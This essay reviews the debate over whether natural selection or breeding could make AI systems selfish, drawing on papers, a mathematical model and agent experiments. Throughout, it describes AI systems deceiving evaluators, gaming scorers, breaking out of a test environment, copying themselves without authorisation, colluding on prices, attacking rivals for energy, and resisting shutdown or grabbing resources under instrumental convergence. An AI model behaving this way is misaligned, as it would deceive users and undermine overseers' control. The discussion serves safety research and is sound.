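Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with a discussion of breeding, and Lewontin's conditions apply to selection by breeders as well as by the environment. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich think this is where his argument goes wrong. He uses a broad meaning of natural selection that includes breeding to show that AI systems undergo it, but to show that it produces selfish creatures, he relies on cases like lions and parasites, which nobody bred. People have bred many kinds of dogs to be meek and obedient, and owners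 often kill dogs that attack people or keep them from mating.

On this account, an animal is domestic if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domestic by that test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass it because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

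An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might fake docility. Boudry and Friederich concede this but reply that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the idea that evolution would produce a scheming AI, but a weaker one to the simpler process that Hendrycks describes, in which graders reward answers that look right. Under such grading, a model can drift towards flattery without any motive. Boudry and Friederich add that for deceit to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without prompting developers to select against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

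Markets are a harder case for them, because competition can produce results that no buyer or seller intended. They respond by pointing to the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they distrust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards.

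The comparison with airlines is too favorable to AI. Airline customers are on board when a plane crashes, the crash makes the news, and investigators can often find the cause. A company whose AI agent cheats someone outside the company may never find out, and may even profit. Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences, the huge range of uses for AI and the difficulty of seeing how it works inside. They reply that a wider range of uses means more kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They admit that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

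Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks only about AI systems whose copying humans control. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect roughly the selfish agents he fears. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that returned to the wild, confirms that domestication is not always one-way. A reader of one of Boudry's essays found some comfort in feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from dogs that humans bred. Escaped AI systems would likewise start out with the habits their developers gave them. How long they kept those habits would depend on whether they helped the systems spread.

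### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative models, agents and robots. Their breeder scenario matches Boudry and Friederich's domestication. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the standard of fitness, so natural selection favours whatever helps a variant spread. A real example is Tierra, a safely enclosed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

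Unlike Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues don't claim that commercial AI has already reached the dangerous stage, but they worry that breeding could lead there. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the mechanism. Farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect the farmers' control over breeding, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. An escaped system wouldn't have to be cleverer than humans to manipulate them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The institute adds that AI systems and humans depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copier would sooner or later divert what people need to survive.

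Boudry answered in a PNAS letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his longer version of the argument, compares AI systems to chess programs, which developers have spent decades selecting for playing strength. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. He concludes that a drive for dominance arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, not from ability alone.

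Chess programs are weak evidence for this by his own earlier standards. He and Friederich wrote in their paper that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI systems that understand both. The worry about control concerns systems with that understanding.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers, and copy or modify it cheaply. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for whatever holds attention, and a criminal for whatever breaks into computers. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced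 the breeds of dog, and he argues that similar variety among the people selecting AI systems makes it less likely that all of them will converge on one selfish type. He compares an AI made addictive for profit to cigarettes, because in both cases the harm comes from human intentions.

Boudry is right that AI development isn't blind selection, but thousands of deliberate choices can still produce a result that nobody chose, like the farming societies in Assadi's account of agriculture. Comparing the people who make these choices to breeders therefore doesn't show that anyone controls the outcome.

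In their July reply, Müller and colleagues defended the claim that even breeding can go wrong, arguing that people will have to judge AI systems by their behaviour as the systems become more complex, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophes. Some arithmetic supports this. A system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks, on average, has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100,000 tasks without a failure. It would fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks. Testers would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

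In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will select on outward behaviour and that this carries some risk, but says that all breeders did the same until recently. Their usual success shows that such breeding can work, but it doesn't answer the point about scale. A rare fault that a dog breeder overlooked affected one litter, whereas an AI system with such a fault could have millions of copies in use within a month. However, a fault too rare for testers to notice gives a variant no advantage in the tests. It survives by luck or because it accompanies a trait that testers reward. The rare-failure argument is therefore a good reason to distrust breeding, but it doesn't by itself explain why selection would make AI systems selfish.

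Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle. Under the version adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats. They add that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, policy should address the worst case in that range. Boudry objects that delay also causes harm. He argues that excessive fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and that several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though it prevented more clots than it caused. He allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but doubts that expertise in machine learning helps anyone judge what it takes for a system to have goals.

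Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a comparison with the start of the COVID pandemic. Boudry replied that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have constrained them with stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anybody knew all the routes.

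Both sides agree that software can evolve, that whether humans control reproduction matters more than whether the process is called "selection", and that AI systems evolving in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry also supports the ban on releasing self-copying agents that Müller and colleagues propose. They disagree about how near the danger is, whether selecting for intelligence weakens control, and whether misleading output from current models counts as deception. Boudry thinks a model trained on human writing produces deceit the same way it produces declarations of love, by continuing a story.

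They also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Boudry accepts that any control short of perfect selects for the systems best able to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He says parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely finish off their prey. In a footnote, he acknowledges that early humans were an exception, since they helped drive several species of large animals to extinction. He answers that those animals had no intelligent allies, while humans would have domesticated AI on their side.

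### What present systems show

Developers today shape AI systems mostly through gradient descent, in which no variant outbreeds another. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must fight to survive. Boudry infers that a deployed chatbot has nothing at stake when it misleads a user, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

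That inference seems too quick. Developers can train a later model on records of which answers users preferred, and they tend to keep the designs that sell. A habit that pleases users can therefore affect the next model, even if the chatbot gains nothing in any ordinary sense. The effect is indirect, and developers can train the habit out. Boudry says that developers invariably retrain models that deceive, and he cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better scores on alignment tests. If the tests measure the right thing, this is good evidence that developers are in control.

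The number of generations matters as well. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a habit that gives them a 1% advantage in each generation. They will make up half the population after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.01} \approx 462 \text{ generations}$$

A 50% advantage would cut the 462 generations to about 11. If a company replaces its models twice a year, the weak advantage would take 231 years and the strong one less than six. Mild customer preferences have therefore hardly had time to change AI systems through selection alone, but strong ones could matter within a few years. A program that bred a new generation every hour would complete 462 generations in under three weeks.

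Since the 1960s, researchers have used "genetic algorithms", which vary candidate solutions and keep the best. Müller and colleagues point out that developers now apply similar cycles of variation and selection to the instructions given to a language model and to whole models. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Because the agents write code and the system is itself code, an agent that programs better can also be better at producing its successors.

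Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises, and that agents reproduce only if they do well on them. His argument is stronger here. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario that runs quickly and selects for the ability to breed, among other things. It would become an ecosystem only if something other than those tests began to determine which agents had successors.

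The question becomes harder when AI systems help build later ones. As an example of human control, Boudry and Friederich remarked that GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. That still fairly describes how companies release models, but humans can do less and less of the work long before AI systems compete in anything like this way. Hendrycks expects that if AIs run the projects that develop new AIs, humans will lose influence over how the next generation behaves. Boudry and Friederich think that even then selection would not be blind, because very intelligent systems would plan their own development and would be unlikely to submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection.

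A single AI system with no rivals might escape natural selection by planning its own successors. If there are several systems, selection still acts between their lineages, because one that plans its successors with great foresight can lose out to another whose plans lead to faster growth.

Evidence on self-copying is most relevant to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly instructed to, and a 2026 one in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say evolution didn't cause this behaviour, but self-copying removes an obstacle to evolution in the wild. An AI system that copies itself exactly can spread but doesn't adapt, like most computer viruses. Evolution would also need heritable differences that affect how well the copies spread, with no human deciding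 which survive.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this as proof that the line between domestic and feral had collapsed, and described the agents' behaviour as self-preservation and replication. However, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. On that reading, they were pursuing a score that humans had set. The breakout was a serious failure of control, but it was natural selection only if it gave some variants more successors than others.

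*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) sets a much stricter test, under which computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. No AI system comes close, because people build the chips and run the power stations. But evolution probably doesn't require complete independence. A virus evolves even though it relies on its host's cells to reproduce, and a program that could find machines to run on wouldn't need its own chip factory. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to assess the whole system of agents around a model, and to set measurable thresholds for when that system can evolve.

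## Which traits does selection favour in models and experiments?

Harris's mathematical model of April 2026 describes a variant of the breeder scenario in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Selection in this model doesn't necessarily improve the systems, and the conditions under which it does can also make them better at deceiving people.

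### A tree of designs

Standard models of biological evolution treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible. A letter of DNA that changes can change back, so a population moves among similar designs and can settle into a steady mix. Harris expects AI to undergo such radical redesigns that a line would almost never return to an earlier design. He therefore models evolution as a tree that branches forever. Each node is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might write.

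The model needs two quantities. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ designs program $n$ as its successor, which depends on how $m$ works and is outside human control. $f_m$ is the fitness of $m$, meaning the computing power that humans give to its successors. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

So people choose how much of each program's work to run, but not what it writes.

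In 1930 R. A. Fisher showed that average fitness can't fall under selection if offspring are exact copies of their parents, but that guarantee disappears once programs redesign themselves. If each program can write only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall to zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but a temporary step down might be the only way to reach a much better design.

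Immediate fitness is therefore a poor guide to which programs last. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead:

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the total amount of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of $n$. The exponent is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose average fitness in one lineage alternates between 4 and 1. The ordinary average of these values is 2.5, but the lineage only quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.1 multiplies by 4.41 in the same time and eventually takes over.

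A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since all of the program's descendants are also the ancestor's. As the tree grows, more and more branches have exponents below the best one. They may do well for many generations, but their share of the population eventually shrinks towards zero. The trait that wins in the long run is the ability to design successors that themselves design good successors. Human breeders would find this hard to select for, because they can test a program today but can't test its later descendants in advance.

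### When fitness does rise

Fitness does rise if every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. Harris proves that if there is also a limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges on that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

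The proof is roughly that once a very fit program appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same high rate, however badly its other successors turn out. Everything that multiplies more slowly shrinks as a share of the total. This repeats whenever a fitter program appears.

A fixed chance of producing *some* successor at least as fit as the parent isn't enough to stop average fitness from swinging up and down forever. The model then guarantees a long-run growth factor of only $\eta$ times the maximum fitness, or a tenth of the maximum if $\eta$ is 10%. Locking also gives much weaker protection when fitness has no limit, because each new program can be so successful that it swamps all the locked copies made before it, while most of its own successors are useless.

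High fitness helps people only if people reward the right thing. Harris shows that if programs' average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and stays within bounds, it settles at the value that goes with maximum fitness. But this result doesn't hold if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because nearly every program can be close to maximum fitness while one causes a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues' point about rare failures raises the same problem.

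### When fooling people pays

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving the people who hand out computing power. He assumes the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population ends up with the highest reachable value of both.

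A small example shows how this can go wrong even before then. Suppose a system's fitness is the factor by which it multiplies each generation. An honest system scores 8 for capability and 0 for deception. A less capable one scores 7 for capability and 3 for successful deception. If they start out equal in number and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive system gains on the honest one by 10 to 8 in every generation. After ten generations its lead is

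$$\left(\frac{10}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 9.3$$

or about nine to one. The people handing out computing power have bred a population that is less capable as well as less honest. If the systems can also redesign themselves, some lineage may later combine a capability of 8 with a deception score of 3, and its total of 11 beats both. That would restore the lost capability but not the honesty.

If people instead allocate computing power by capability alone, the factors become 7 and 8, and the honest system leads by nearly four to one after ten generations. This is Harris's case for judging systems by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by an evaluator's opinion. He claims only that such criteria would remove the specific reward for deceiving human judges, not that they would produce good systems. Programs could still find ways to score well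 without doing what the test was meant to measure.

That seems right, but its application may be limited. A computer can check whether a sum is correct more easily than whether a piece of financial advice was in the customer's interest. Objective tests are therefore easiest to write for raw ability, the trait Müller and colleagues most worry about breeding for. An automated scorer can also become a target, as apparently happened in the Hugging Face breakout.

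The result about deception also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If deceiving people takes effort away from real work, a program may be unable to reach the maximum of both. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that deception raises fitness, but deception lowers fitness if evaluators catch deceivers often enough.

Harris lists several other things his model leaves out. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or merge their code, and they and humans don't react to each other. In reality, people who discovered a fraud would probably change how they allocate computing power, and capable systems might then change how they deceive. Programs in the model also can't take resources from one another. Selection happens only through human allocation, so the model can't show whether selection would favour seizing energy or chips.

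### Parasites in Tierra

Programs evolved to live off each other in Tierra, a digital world that Müller and colleagues use as an example of an ecosystem. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and put it into a block of computer memory, where random errors produced variation. The programs took turns using the processor. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones.

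Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. They took less time to copy because they were shorter. These parasites didn't simply replace their hosts, because they couldn't reproduce without them. Some hosts became resistant, and later programs used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

Of the experiments discussed here, Tierra is the clearest case of selection producing exploitation by itself, since its programs had learned nothing from human writing. But Ray made parasites possible by letting any program read and run its neighbours' code. Parasites of this kind would have done much worse if each program had to use its own copying code. Tierra's programs also did no work for anybody, so there were no customers to reject the bad ones.

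### Cheap answers in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a much more capable kind of program. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before it starts a task. In every round, they all had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

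Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one that used a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. Claude also did the rewriting. Neither the agents nor the rewriter had any information about the payments, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't plan to exploit the market.

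A third set of ten runs had no payments. The experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

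An agent that writes 309 tokens a round in the second market loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in its fifth. Short answers were therefore a large advantage, and the surviving prompts included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". But Claude tends to get such sums right only when it writes out its working, so accuracy collapsed even though the market did not directly reward or penalise it. In eight of the ten runs of this market, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

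Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. Biologists call traits like these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. This is another risk for breeders. A company that selects only for low cost may unintentionally change another trait, and it might not know beforehand which traits are correlated.

The runs without selection are the most useful part of the design because they isolate what the Price equation calls transmission. Accuracy rose in these runs too, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance. The collapse to 10% went against this upward trend, so selection is by far the best explanation for it. Selection can't explain all of the rise to 94%, because accuracy reached 67% without it. Answers in the market with fines were not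 reliably longer than those in the runs without selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they expected short answers to be worse, so the experiment demonstrates a link that was already known. They used only one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Agents in their market also received payment for answers that nobody checked. They accept that bad agents would probably do worse where customers check the work, but point out that customers often can't or don't. The agents never traded or took money from each other, so this was selection without a struggle over resources. Even so, it produced agents that took payment for mostly useless answers. This is close to what Hendrycks calls selfishness, although no agent was pursuing its own interests.

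### Winning customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied conditions closer to the commercial pressures that Hendrycks describes. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. The language model GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers with different life stories, who each said which message they preferred. One training method made the model more likely to write messages like those the readers preferred. Another also taught it to predict the readers' comments.

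A different model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for falsehoods and other problems. These are the rates it found before training and after training that included the readers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
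| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour online | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| False claims on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, an untrained model didn't say what a watch case was made of, while the trained one claimed it was silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

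Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in El and Zou's summary is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 false posts to about 49 in a test of 1,024. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. A small percentage can still matter for a model that writes millions of messages, but by this measure these models remained truthful most of the time.

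It is also hard to tell how much of the rise came from competition. With the simpler training method, Qwen became almost no better at selling (its win rate was 0.08 percentage points above even), but its rate of misleading sales claims still rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That increase amounts to about five extra pitches, and was due either to chance or to something else about the training. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages would have separated the two explanations, as the runs without selection did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

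El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric again increased, on average by 18% and 19% relative to their previous rates. False campaign claims did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The audience evidently affects which of these behaviours are rewarded.

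The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they could hardly spot an invented fact. This corresponds to a near-zero chance of detection in the small model discussed earlier, the condition under which selfish habits spread most easily. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they have outside knowledge. Their one test with people measured persuasion, not whether people could detect fabrications. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

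The training changed how often the models exaggerated, but they had presumably already learned how to do it from human advertisements and campaign speeches. This is still a form of selection, because only some messages shaped the next version of the model, though it acted on behaviours that people had supplied.

Agents can reach a similar result through individual learning, without selection between them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own prompts. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

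### Generosity across generations

Selection can also reward agents for helping others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tried to show this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using three models that developers have long since replaced. Twelve agents played a game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In every round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so a donor couldn't expect repayment from the agent it had helped. But donors saw how the other agent had treated its previous partner, so generosity could earn an agent a good reputation.

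After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

In theory, helping only those with a good reputation can hold out against simple cheats if

$$qb > c$$

where $q$ is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and $b$ and $c$ are again the benefit and cost of helping. Because gifts double in this game, $q$ has to exceed one half. There is a further problem. Agents that give to everyone do just as well as careful givers while no cheats are around. If they become common, cheats can return and live off them. A lasting norm therefore has to let good agents refuse to help bad ones without losing their own good reputation.

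The models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became much more cooperative in three of the five runs. The average gift in the first generation was between 50% and 54% of what the donor had in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o's agents grew poorer over the generations in all five runs. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then declined sharply.

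Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the other agent's. Having this option helped Claude's agents, which used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in about 14% and ended up with fewer resources.

The GPT-4o runs count against the idea that copies of one model will naturally help each other. All twelve agents ran on the same model, but they passed on different strategies, so they did not necessarily share the helpful trait, which is what matters for Hamilton's rule. They were also competing to finish in the top half of the group, so a gift could lower the giver's rank.

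It isn't clear that selection produced the cooperation in Claude's runs either. The agents knew that their goal was to end up with as much as possible and that the best half would survive, so they could reason about strategy from the start. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out a bias in how the models rewrite strategies. But there is also some sign of selection, since the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with only two of the best GPT-4o run.

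No humans took part in the game, so the agents were generous only to each other. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different firms might cooperate to manipulate prices. Pilgrim and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Tian, in which agents colluded on prices after a language model wrote strategic guidance for them.

### Greed and aggression without selection

Some experiments that people might take as evidence about selection involve no selection. For example, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of five agents could share a resource for 12 months without destroying it. In one version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month. If each catches 11, the stock falls to 90 tons,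 then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month there are too few fish for each agent to catch 11 tons again.

The agents talked to each other after each harvest. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. These are 2024 models, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

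The failures don't show that competition makes agents greedy. No agent left successors, and the experimenters had worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. Piatti and colleagues think most of the models failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt included a one-sentence warning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the warning as telling each agent that the shared resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount.

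Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer's greed came from its prompt, but the result is still relevant to selection because it suggests that a cooperative group can be fragile if a greedy variant appears for any reason. It doesn't show whether such a variant would spread. A greedy agent can take more than its neighbours and still end up with less than it would have had in a group that kept the lake stocked.

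Agents can behave more alarmingly when resources are scarce. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation. Agents lose energy whenever they move or wait, and die when it runs out. They can gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompts described these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive or reproduce. When energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially.

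In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. A settled drive to survive probably would not depend so much on one word, although there may be good reason to act differently in a game.

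In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always did so when the path was safe. When the path led through deadly poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time.

The agents in each of these tests used the same model and the same starting instructions, so there was little or no variation for selection to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' original training on text, which includes many descriptions of people and animals trying to stay alive. If they are right, preventing AI systems from evolving would not remove this behaviour, because evolution among AI systems didn't produce it.

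## Would an AI that had not evolved still compete for resources?

Some of Masumori and Ikegami's agents attacked each other over energy even though there had been no selection among AI systems. The benefit of preventing such selection therefore depends on where the motive to compete comes from.

### Drives that evolution built

The reassuring view is that the motive to compete for resources comes from evolution, so a designed system need not have it. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, quoted in an essay summarising Boudry and Friederich's paper, argues that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. He says intelligence and survival are separate in AI, so the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

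Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the biology behind this view. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, and it dies if its supply of food, water or light stops. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that steer them towards what they need and away from what harms them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Organisms also had to compete for what they needed, so they evolved an urge to take as much as possible and to keep others from taking it. Heylighen traces pecking orders, wars and coups to this urge.

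AI systems did not evolve by competing for resources. They produce answers for people rather than building and maintaining themselves, and data centre staff keep the power on. If the electricity failed, Heylighen says, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Users set its goals and favour systems that please them, so he expects AI to become submissive. He worries more about chatbots that encourage people's delusions than about chatbots that seize power.

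This describes a chatbot between two prompts well. It is less accurate for an agent that works on one task for days, has money to spend and can detect that its computing budget is running out. Such an agent might buy more computing time because it can't finish the task otherwise, even if it has no urge to live.

### Resources as a means

This reasoning is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation as means to those goals. *The Basic AI Drives*, an early statement of the claim by the AI researcher Omohundro (2008), defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Unlike the drives Heylighen describes, these need no evolutionary past, because an agent could arrive at them by working out what its goal requires.

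In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to resist being unplugged. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. Better algorithms would improve all its future play, and more matter and energy would help with nearly everything. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms. Omohundro doubts that a rule against rewriting its own code would restrain it for long, since it could build a second program to do the forbidden work.

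Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that if others already own the resources, such systems will be motivated to get them by means ranging from trade to theft and murder.

Omohundro also compares this process with evolution. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Rivals in a market or an ecosystem exploit such inconsistencies, which pushes agents to become more rational. But competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, while a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every weakness it can find. If he is right, a system with no rivals could pursue its goal more single-mindedly than one shaped by competition.

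Bostrom generalised the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's claim that a broad spectrum of agents will probably pursue certain things because they would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources. He combines this with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Even an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could therefore have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats. For such an agent, humans might be both a resource and a threat.

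### A region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions. At every step the agent acts in each region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. Events in one region affect another only through the agent's pool of resources. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

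$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is in effect all-knowing and always chooses the best possible plan. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ stays the same whatever happens there.

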